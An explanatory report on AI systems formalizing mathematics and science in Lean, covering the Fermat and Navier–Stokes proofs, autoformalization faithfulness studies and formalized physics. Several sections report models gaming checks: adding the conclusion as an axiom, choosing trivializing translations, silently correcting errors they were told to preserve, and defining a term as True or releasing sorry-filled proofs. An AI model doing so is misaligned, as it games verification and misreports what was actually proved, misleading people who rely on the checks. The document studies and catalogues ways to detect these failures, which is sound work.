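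Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents usually reviewed each other's lemma statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing in words that a certain case was fine. A second agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma. The agents also forecast poorly, expecting one step to take weeks when it took two hours and sixteen minutes.

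Prove2Me checks each proof separately and treats the statements it relies on as true, so if theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass. The platform's "proved" mark was therefore not enough to establish the final theorem. Anthropic recompiled all the theorems and built them as a single project, which would have failed if anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms had been used. Comparator confirmed the statement and the axioms and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. Nanoda, the second kernel, also accepted it, in a version with small changes for speed.

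The most thorough outside check came from Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community project to formalize the same theorem since 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* summarizes his account. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. Because of recent bugs in Lean's kernel, he also looked for cheating and had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned and found that they defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs.

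Buzzard also thinks the result adds nothing to mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure Wiles's proof was right, and the Lean version follows the early literature on it. But he was impressed that a group of agents had formalized thousands of pages of literature from start to finish in 11 days.

People wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, though they sometimes suggested priorities. The run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model. The Next Web estimates that these tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic considers roughly comparable. The estimate excludes the cost of the text the agents read and the computers that ran Lean. Buzzard's grant was £1 million over five years, for a project with wider aims.

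The time required seems to be falling quickly. Anthropic researchers announced on 9 November that the same job now takes 30 hours, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

### Formalizing whole bodies of mathematics

In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced four large formalizations within about a week. One was of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Many mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had understood all of it. Two years earlier, a participant on Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for Lean users, had called the proof hopeless for humans to formalize because of its length, but thought it would suit AI because it needs much less background theory than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

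Axiom's other three projects were the Stacks Project (a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry), the Weil conjectures, and seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the work, and quotes Johan Commelin, the director of the Mathlib Initiative, calling it impressive. Such approval is some evidence of quality, because experts do not give it to every large project. For example, they found many errors in Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks in May.

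Axiom also reports that it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification. If the company is right, peer review let many small mistakes through, but none of them endangered the theorem.

A formal proof adds more when experts have real doubts than it does for Fermat's Last Theorem, where it could hardly raise anyone's confidence. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and with Helfgott's repairs the argument grew to more than 500 pages. By 10 November 2026 a formal proof existed, according to Quanta Magazine, and the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman called the news "huge". The formal proof could replace a judgement about 500 difficult pages with a mechanical check, though someone still has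 to read the formal statement.

Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources. Three Anthropic researchers with personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's related theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Axiom's prover was first on Lean's public leaderboard on 23 November 2026, with 264 problems solved. These included Wang and Zahl's recent proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional shape can be deformed into a sphere continuously but not smoothly. The organizers prefer problems that already have a published solution, so a high rank mostly reflects skill at turning known arguments into Lean.

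### Thin libraries and unreadable proofs

The leaderboard also favours problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. FrontierMath Erdős has a similar restriction. Many Erdős problems are about whole numbers, graphs or points in the plane, which take little work to define. In fields where Mathlib has few definitions, someone must first write the missing ones, and each new definition can make the formal version differ from what mathematicians mean.

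Missing theorems are a separate obstacle. A paper can cite a standard result, but a Lean proof needs a proof of that result too. If Mathlib lacks it, the model has to recreate it, which may use more of the budget than the new argument does. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money before it has formalized the background. This makes it hard to tell from a failure whether the conjecture is difficult or Mathlib lacks the necessary background.

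The Fermat agents had the budget to build what was missing, including much of the theory of modular curves. But they proved the major theorems only in the special cases the argument needed, so other projects cannot simply use them as general results. The agents also repeated a lot of work. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 files needed individual repair. Compiling everything takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory.

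Mathlib will not accept the proof in its present form. Contributors must understand any AI-written content they submit, and the published files have machine-made names and no comments. Even suitable material would have to wait, because Mathlib had around 3,000 open contributions when Buzzard wrote about the proof, and its maintainers do not accept reviews by AI.

Understanding new results takes longer still. Bloom has written provisional explanations of Astra's five solutions, and for Problem 1 he recast the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He is confident the proofs are correct because Lean accepted them, but he does not think mathematicians have properly understood them yet.

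## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if the formal statement differs from what its author meant. The risk is greatest in autoformalization, where a model translates ordinary mathematical text into Lean and nobody may read the result.

### Three small examples

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that withdrawals can never overdraw an account, and writes this:

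```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts the proof. The type `Nat` contains only the whole numbers from 0 up, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 - 5 is 0. The theorem is therefore true for every withdrawal, even one larger than the balance, and proving it does not rule out an overdraft. With `Int`, which includes negative whole numbers, the statement is false and cannot be proved.

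The next theorem states that some real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0:

```lean
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := by
  exact ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The equation has no solution in ordinary mathematics. But Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero, so *x* = 0 is a solution in Lean. An author who wants the usual meaning has to add the condition that *x* is not 0.

In the last example, the original sentence is "If a whole number is greater than 3 and less than 5, it is 4", and the translator has reversed both inequalities:

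```lean
theorem must_be_four (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 4 := by
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 5, so the hypotheses contradict each other and anything follows from them. The same proof would work if the conclusion were *n* = 1000. It would also work for the correct translation, so its success doesn't show that the signs are wrong.

Mistranslations in more advanced mathematics can be harder to spot. *The Faithfulness Gap* discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. A faithful translation states that if the set is not empty, it contains a point *x* where *f*(*x*) is at least as large as *f*(*y*) for every *y* in the set. Without the condition that the set is not empty, the theorem is false, because an empty set has no points. If the translator swaps the quantifiers, the theorem becomes "for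 every *y* there is an *x* with *f*(*x*) at least as large as *f*(*y*)", which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. All three versions compile, and the trivial one is the easiest to prove.

### How often models mistranslate

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an agent that used Lean's error messages to repair its translations of 227 statements. Of the translations, 198 compiled, but only 131 of those passed the paper's test for faithfulness. People reviewed the other 67 and agreed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled did not state the intended theorem.

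The repair loop contributes to the problem because a model can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix before multiplying. The step could not compile with the error, so the system corrected the error despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding mistakes.

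The same thing happens with whole proofs. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, took informal proofs from two sets of mathematics problems and altered a value, a symbol or a step, sometimes making the proof wrong. A faithful translation would keep the alteration, but the seven models they tested mostly failed to keep it. The models' success also varied when the researchers only paraphrased the theorem and proof.

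A model that writes both the translation and the proof might also cheat by choosing a translation that makes the proof easy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives some premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then try to prove the theorem or its negation. In some runs the researchers told it which answer to prove, whether or not that answer was right. In others they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

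When the models did all of this in one pass, 87–99% of their outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. Models that had to prove a wrong answer usually reported failure. A judge model examined 124 wrong answers whose proofs compiled and rated 95 of the translations faithful. It rated 35% of the translations unfaithful with the hint and 16% without it, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 unfaithful translations.

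Kim and colleagues also tried splitting the task, so that the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases across 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. An axiom report would list the addition, but the premises are also listed as axioms, so someone would still have to compare the list with the English text.

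DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated premises in the first. For one problem, it wrote in its chain of thought that one reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and it chose that reading. In a single-pass run, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge model did not catch the error. Kim and colleagues therefore acknowledge that they may have missed some unfaithful translations. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

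Errors in the formal statements can also distort the scores of systems that only write proofs. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B for problems in the miniF2F benchmark. The kernel accepted all of them, and none contained `sorry`, though 11 relied on native evaluation. But an automatic text comparison rated 15.2% of DeepSeek's test items as mismatches between the English problem and the Lean statement. The provers are given these statements, so the mismatches come from the benchmark. Text similarity is a crude measure of mathematical meaning, but the result is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotation. Yang and colleagues also found that the proofs released for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of a proof.

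### Meta's 26 textbooks

In May 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The resulting library had 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems) in about 500,000 lines of code. Lean users soon found serious problems, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes several of their comments from an online discussion.

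Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements. He could not find a translation without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry folder, which Meta listed as about 60% complete. He found that the AI had proved exactly the results Mathlib already contained and had failed on everything else. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful. The comments do not give an error rate for all 26 books.

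Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. *M2F* (2026), which describes another system for formalizing textbooks, warns that model reviewers can share blind spots. For that system, human auditors compared every theorem used as a proof target with the source text and found nothing to correct. So Meta's failure does not show that models can't translate textbooks faithfully.

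### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a singularity. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the proof and finished it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. The company published a paper and the Lean files, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster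 alleges the company started after learning of his work with Levent Alpöge and used their method. OpenAI denies this.

To judge the result, a reader must check whether the formal theorem states the Millennium problem, whether the formal proof is valid, and whether the paper contains the argument that Lean checked.

The formal statement appears to match the official problem. Charles Fefferman's 2000 problem statement includes alternatives C and D, which say that solutions can break down and allow an external force on the fluid. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of the Lean files, gives two theorems that correspond to C and D. The first states that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a similar result for a fluid whose motion repeats in space.

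However, Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts have a different problem in mind, the one without an external force. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but "the most important problem" unsolved. The English problem statement already differed from what people wanted to know, and a perfect translation into Lean would preserve that difference.

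Few dispute that the formal proof is valid. Anyone can download the files and run them through Lean, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct. The remaining doubts, such as the chance of an unknown kernel bug, apply to any Lean proof.

But the paper's argument differs from the one Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues describe two differences in detail in a comparison they published online on 6 October.

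Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation whose solution requires dividing each wave component of a function *F* by a number that can be very small. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The difference comes from how fast the wave components shrink as their frequency *k* increases:

- Assuming *m* + 4 derivatives makes the components of *F* shrink like 1/*k*^(*m*+4).
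- Taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies them by up to *k*^*m*, and the division by small numbers costs another factor of *k*.
- This leaves terms of size 1/*k*³, which have a finite sum in two dimensions.

The Lean proof instead uses a sum of terms of size 1/*k*⁴, so it needs one more derivative. The result is enough for the Lean proof but weaker than the paper's lemma.

The second difference is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure in terms of the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean version's bound also depends on how rapidly this difference varies in space, and its proof avoids a theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues show that the paper's bound cannot be derived from the Lean one.

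These differences show that Lean has not verified at least two of the paper's bounds. They do not show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. The researchers checked both cases by hand, and GPT-6 Astra also pointed out the discrepancies. The researchers expect similar problems in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, but have only examined it preliminarily.

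Such differences can arise when a model corrects an argument while formalizing it. In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Astra returned a correct proof with the right factors. A loop that stops when Lean accepts a proof rewards such repairs, even though a reader may then believe that Lean has verified the original argument.

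OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, Lean supports the theorem, but people still have to check the paper. The newspaper reports that Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported in September that mathematicians believed the 166-page paper was technically correct but had learned little from it. On 21 September, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to help review and share its results. At the end of October, mathematicians were still trying to follow the paper's reasoning.

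### Ways to check a translation

No program can check every translation correctly. Bastounis and colleagues prove this with definitions such as "let *n* be the smallest whole number for which this equation has no whole-number solution". Such a number may not exist. For example, *x* + *y* = *n* always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean accepts theorems about an *n* that the original text failed to define. No program can determine for every equation of this kind whether *n* exists, although a mathematician or a program can settle particular cases, such as *x* + *y* = *n*.

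Automatic checks can therefore be useful without being perfect. *The Faithfulness Gap* compares several on about 2,100 pairs of English statements and Lean translations. More than half of the translations contain a deliberate error, such as a missing hypothesis or swapped quantifiers. Each check wrongly flagged about 2–3% of the faithful translations.

| Check | Unfaithful translations caught |
|---|---|
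| Lean compiles the statement | 11% |
| A prover can prove the statement | 41% |
| Translation back into English | 59% |
| A language model judges the pair | 63% |
| Lean tests what the statement implies | 90% |

In the last method, a model lists some statements that should follow from the original theorem and some that should not. Lean then tries to derive each one from the translation.

The paper also reports that 19% of one strong system's translations of graduate-level analysis were unfaithful. If the detection rates in the table also apply to these translations, a successful proof raises the probability that a translation is faithful from 81% to only about 88%. A model judge's approval raises it to 92%, and passing the implication tests raises it to 98%.

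The last figure may be too optimistic, because those tests target the same kinds of error that the researchers put into the translations. On 384 translations written by a model, the method agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. The paper is also inconsistent about the 41%, which is attributed to compilation in its abstract and to provability in its results table.

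A second model can translate the Lean statement back into English for someone to compare with the original. This can expose a missing hypothesis or a reversed inequality, but the second translation may also be wrong or omit Lean's conventions. The bank theorem would probably come back as "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero", which is what the programmer meant, so the comparison would miss the error.

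Asking a model to judge the pair directly has similar limits. In a small test reported in *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful*, zhi0467 took 31 votes on each pair from the model Qwen3.6-27B. Only 76% of the translations it approved were faithful. More votes helped little because the votes were unanimous on 88% of the pairs.

**Proving two formalizations equivalent.** If a trusted translation already exists, Lean can check a proof that a new one is logically equivalent to it. But any two statements provable in Lean are equivalent in this sense, because both are true. For example, the faithful theorem about maximum values is equivalent to the trivial version with swapped quantifiers. The check is more informative if the equivalence has a short proof that does not prove both theorems separately.

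*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the translation to match a reference once Lean has unfolded the definitions. This test can reject a faithful translation that expresses the same idea differently. Both tests need a correct reference, which usually doesn't exist for a new theorem. Two translations by the same model can also contain the same mistake.

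**Testing definitions on known cases.** *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that in its system's first run, all five formalizations were empty files, which compiled without errors. After the researchers required some content, the system defined "congruent number" as `True`. A congruent number is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The number 6 is congruent because it is the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, but 1 is not congruent. Testing the definition on these two numbers would have exposed the problem. Such tests are less useful for abstract objects with few easy examples, and a definition that passes them all can still be wrong in an untested case.

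**Trying to prove the negation.** If Lean accepts a proof that the translated statement is false, and the original theorem is true, then the translation is wrong. This check would catch the missing words "not empty" in the theorem about maximum values. It cannot catch a statement that is true for the wrong reason, such as the bank theorem. Contradictory hypotheses need a separate check, in which a prover tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. Either check can miss a defect because the proof is too hard to find. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses both checks on Lean benchmarks, but notes that finding many defects still requires understanding what the problem means.

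An expert can find out what theorem Lean has accepted by reading its statement, without reading millions of lines of proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is one line about whole numbers. The Navier–Stokes theorem takes more work because the reader also has to check the definitions it uses. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a tool that collects these definitions from a project but doesn't go into outside libraries such as Mathlib, so a reader still has to know that Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0.

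Expert knowledge can also catch errors that automatic tests miss. One statement in *The Faithfulness Gap* is about maps between groups, which are sets with an operation that can always be undone. If such a map preserves the operation and sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, where the operation may not be reversible, and the main method accepted the translation. The monoid version is false, although the paper treats the change as a difference in convention. One counterexample maps the whole numbers with addition to 0 and 1, with the operation of taking the larger number. It sends 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1, so only 0 goes to 0, but 1 and 2 both go to 1.

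A reader cannot tell from the statement alone whether a paper's proof matches the Lean proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that pairs each theorem in a paper with its likely counterpart in Lean and separately looks for `sorry` and added axioms. The tool makes it easier to notice a lemma that was proved in Lean only in a weaker form, or not at all. *Unit* (2026) proposes writing more detailed informal proofs whose steps correspond to named parts of the formal proof, but a person still has to compare the two.

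## How far formal reasoning reaches in science

A Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem settles a mathematical question because mathematicians choose their axioms. Scientists can also derive consequences in Lean, but they have to start from assumptions about how gases or diseases behave, and those assumptions may be false.

### What can serve as a premise

A prediction about gas in a sealed cylinder may rest on several kinds of premise:

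- A **definition** fixes what a word means. "Isothermal" means that the temperature is the same in every state of the gas. A definition can be useless, but it can't be false.
- A **mathematical model** describes a simplified system. In the ideal gas model, molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, which isn't exactly true of any real gas.
- A **measured value**, such as a pressure of 1.00 atmosphere, has a margin of error and depends on a working instrument.
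- An **empirical generalization** summarizes many observations. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. It fits many gases well at low pressure.

Lean treats these premises alike. It checks what follows from them and has no means of checking them against the world.

How an author writes a premise in Lean also matters. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) recommends stating physical assumptions as hypotheses of the theorem rather than as axioms, because incompatible axioms can undermine every later result. Suppose someone declares *P* × *V* = *n* × *R* × *T* as an axiom for all real numbers. Setting *P* and *V* to 1 and *n* to 0 gives 1 = 0, and then every statement has a proof. The author meant the pressure and volume of a gas, but the axiom covers any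 five numbers. The same equation is harmless as a hypothesis about one particular gas, and anyone who reads the theorem can see that it is assumed.

### A valid derivation with a false prediction

Boyle's law states that a fixed amount of gas at constant temperature has the same value of *P* × *V* in every state. It follows from the ideal gas law:

```lean
theorem boyle (P₁ V₁ P₂ V₂ n R T : ℝ)
    (h₁ : P₁ * V₁ = n * R * T)
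    (h₂ : P₂ * V₂ = n * R * T) :
    P₁ * V₁ = P₂ * V₂ := by
  rw [h₁, h₂]
```

The hypotheses `h₁` and `h₂` state the ideal gas law for the gas before and after a change. The tactic `rw` replaces each side of the goal with `n * R * T`, which leaves an equation that is true by definition.

According to the theorem, compressing 1,000 litres of nitrogen from 1 atmosphere to 1,000 atmospheres at a constant 0 °C reduces its volume to 1 litre. The real volume is about 2 litres, because the molecules are so crowded that their own size matters.

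The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the compressed gas because `h₂` is false there. Someone who measured 2 litres would know that at least one premise was false, but couldn't tell which from logic alone. The temperature might have risen, or the pressure gauge might be faulty. The formal statement helps by listing the premises to investigate.

Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, proved a more general version. They defined a thermodynamic system as having a pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance in each state, and an ideal gas as a system that obeys the gas law. They then proved Boyle's law for every ideal gas that is closed and isothermal. Those two conditions are easy to miss in the short version above, where they appear only because `n` and `T` are the same for both states.

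### Formalized chemistry

Bobbin and colleagues' main examples concern adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a surface. Irving Langmuir's 1918 model gives the fraction of the surface that is covered:

1. Molecules land at a rate *k*ₐ*PS*, where *P* is the pressure, *S* the concentration of free sites and *k*ₐ a constant.
2. They leave at a rate *k*_d*A*, where *A* is the concentration of occupied sites and *k*_d another constant.
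3. At equilibrium the rates are equal, so *A* = *KPS*, where *K* = *k*ₐ/*k*_d.
4. The covered fraction, *A*/(*S* + *A*), is therefore *KP*/(1 + *KP*).

Half the surface is covered when *KP* is 1, and 90% is covered when it is 9. To complete the proof in Lean, Bobbin and colleagues had to add conditions that the usual derivation omits, such as that *S* and *k*_d are not zero. The handwritten derivation in their manuscript contained a typing error that they and the peer reviewers missed, but a reader of the preprint found it. The same error in the Lean version would have made the proof fail.

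In Langmuir's model, coverage can never exceed 100%. On many real surfaces, molecules also settle on top of other molecules, so the prediction fails even though the algebra is right. BET theory, developed by Brunauer, Emmett and Teller in 1938, allows any number of layers. Bobbin and colleagues derived its central formula in Lean, which required summing infinite series.

Bobbin and colleagues had trouble with the next step in the 1938 paper. The adsorbed volume should grow without limit as the gas approaches the pressure at which it condenses. The formula grows without limit at a certain pressure, so the paper concludes that the two pressures are the same. This argument works only if a constant in the formula, *C*, is at least 1. If *C* is 0.5, for example, the formula goes to infinity at two positive pressures, one twice the other. Bobbin and colleagues couldn't reproduce the argument in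 Lean, so they made the equality of the two pressures a premise. Formalizing this famous derivation exposed a hidden condition but did not show that the result was wrong.

When a member of the team described the proof to an experimentalist who works on adsorption, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". Bobbin and colleagues accept the point and claim only that the derivation is correct.

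### Formalized physics

The largest physics library in Lean began as *HepLean* (2024), a project to put results from high-energy physics into a form computers can check. It later became PhysLean, then Physlib when it merged with a quantum information library. Each contribution starts from whatever assumptions suit the calculation, rather than from one set of axioms for all of physics. Later work can derive a contribution's assumptions from deeper ones.

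Physlib led to the clearest case so far of formalization exposing an error in physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) examined a widely cited 2006 paper about a theory with two Higgs fields instead of one. Such a theory is stable only if its potential energy has a lower limit. The 2006 paper gave a condition that was supposed to hold exactly when this limit exists.

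For each direction in the space of possible field values, the energy is *rJ*₂ + *r*²*J*₄, where *r* measures how large the fields are, and *J*₂ and *J*₄ are numbers that depend on the direction. The condition requires that, in every direction, either *J*₄ is positive, or *J*₄ is zero and *J*₂ is not negative. Each direction then has a lowest energy, which is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄) when *J*₂ is negative. But stability requires a single lower bound on the energy that holds in all directions.

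In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, *J*₂ = *k*₂ and *J*₄ = (1 − *k*₁)², where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two coordinates of the direction. On the circle *k*₁² + *k*₂² = 1, with *k*₂ negative, the lowest energy is −2.25 when *k*₁ is 0.8, −24.75 when it is 0.98 and −249.75 when it is 0.998. It keeps falling as *k*₁ approaches 1. At *k*₁ = 1, both *J*₂ and *J*₄ are zero, so the condition holds in every direction although the energy has no lower limit. The error in the 2006 paper was, in effect, to assume that if the energy has a lower limit in each direction, one limit works for all of them.

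The error probably does little practical damage, because it affects only theories on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use a simpler criterion that avoids it. Tooby-Smith believes it is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper. He chose the paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalize, and he worries that many others contain similar errors. One error among the first few papers formalized is too little evidence to estimate an error rate. He wrote the Lean code without extensive use of AI, so the case is evidence for the value of formalization, not for AI's ability to do it.

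Other projects have proved results without overturning any:

- The generalized quantum Stein's lemma concerns how well measurements can tell quantum states apart. Researchers had already found a gap in the original proof. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, formalization confirmed a corrected proof and found further minor imprecisions.
- *Formalization of QFT* (2026) describes the construction in Lean of a quantum field whose particles don't interact, with a proof that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The team had to pick a topic that already had a rigorous proof, because much of the physics literature deliberately works at a looser standard.
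- *Physics as Code* (2026) replaces a search through candidate particle theories with a completeness theorem. The theorem covers only the charges that the particles carry.

### Results that nobody can prove

Physicists trust many results that have no rigorous proof. One is the Seiberg–Witten solution, which exactly describes the low-energy behaviour of certain quantum theories. The working draft *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) formalizes the argument for its simplest case. It states the physics as eight hypotheses, H0 to H7, and assumes five classical theorems that Mathlib lacks as mathematical axioms. Lean verifies that, given these assumptions, the solution exists and is essentially unique.

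In Douglas's view, this suits AI-written physics because the characteristic error of AI systems is to present an invented assumption as if it had been derived. In Lean, the assumption has to appear somewhere, but a reader has to check both the axiom report, which lists the five mathematical theorems, and the theorem's statement, which contains the physical hypotheses.

Some of those hypotheses initially had no content. H6 describes certain quantum corrections as a series with adjustable coefficients. In an early version, the first coefficient could absorb any discrepancy, so every candidate solution satisfied the hypothesis. Lean accepted it because its rules allow empty assumptions. Douglas found such problems by checking whether each hypothesis could be satisfied trivially.

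He also ran 278 checks comparing computable statements with separate numerical software. Such checks also have limits. After one set of proposed axioms passed 62 numerical checks at 40-digit precision, an AI reviewer told to look for faults found three gaps in what the axioms stated.

Krippendorf and colleagues find that current models are good at proving stated theorems but less reliable at writing definitions. They warn that a theorem can have a name that sounds like a physical law even though its content is already built into a definition. For instance, a model could define the momentum after a collision as the momentum before it, then prove a theorem called `momentum_conserved`. Physlib often requires supporting lemmas that test a new definition on known special cases, symmetries and limits. Min, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that no current method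 attempts to automatically formalize a theory's axioms and basic definitions in the way they propose. This gap matters more in physics than in mathematics because physics papers often don't separate definitions from assumptions and interpretation.

### Translating a question into logic for a solver

Many everyday questions need only a few rules and facts, and no library. A language model can translate these into logic and leave the inference to a solver, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from them. Suppose a laboratory has this rule: "A sample may travel at room temperature if it is freeze-dried and has passed a sterility test." Sample 12 is freeze-dried but failed the test. May it travel at room temperature?

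1. The model chooses symbols: *F* for freeze-dried, *S* for passed the sterility test, *R* for may travel at room temperature.
2. It translates the rule as "*F* and *S* together imply *R*", and the facts as "*F*" and "not *S*".
3. The solver looks for a case in which the rule and the facts hold and *R* is true. It finds one, because the rule requires nothing of a sample that failed the test.
4. It looks for a case in which they hold and *R* is false, and finds one too.
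5. Neither answer follows, so the solver reports that the question is undetermined.

Most people would answer no, because they read the "if" as "only if". The result depends on which reading the model chooses:

| Translation of the rule | Can *R* be true? | Can *R* be false? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* and *S* imply *R* | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| *R* exactly when *F* and *S* | No | Yes | No |

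The solver's inference is correct in both rows. If the laboratory meant "only if", the rule forbids the shipment, but the first translation doesn't determine whether the shipment is allowed.

Three systems from 2023 established this approach. Logic-LM sends each problem to a solver suited to its type and returns any error messages to the model, which can use them to repair its translation. LINC has the model translate the problem into first-order logic several times, runs a theorem prover on each translation and takes a majority vote of the results. The vote helps with occasional translation errors, but not if the model misreads a word such as "if" the same way every time. Faithful Chain-of-Thought has the model write its reasoning partly as code, which a separate program runs to get the answer. The answer therefore comes from the code, but the code doesn't show why the model translated the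 question as it did.

Amazon Web Services sells a related product called Automated Reasoning checks. It turns a document, such as a company's policy, into logical rules and checks a model's answers against them. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but this is its own figure and doesn't show how often the product does worse. The product also can't determine whether the document itself is right.

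### Should scientific answers be formal derivations?

Some researchers want formal proof to become a normal requirement. Tooby-Smith argues for making it the gold standard for physics papers, and Krippendorf and colleagues call formalization a necessary part of dealing with the volume of AI-generated results. Tooby-Smith maintains Physlib, and Krippendorf's co-author Sarra works for a company that develops formalization tools, so both have a stake in the outcome.

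The case for formal reasoning is strongest for long derivations. If an AI system produces 50 pages of algebra, a physicist could check the definitions and a short list of premises, and let Lean check the rest. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument for mathematics in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, but they see formal reasoning as complementing ordinary-language reasoning, not replacing it.

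Formal inference doesn't remove doubt about the premises, and that doubt grows with the number of premises. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

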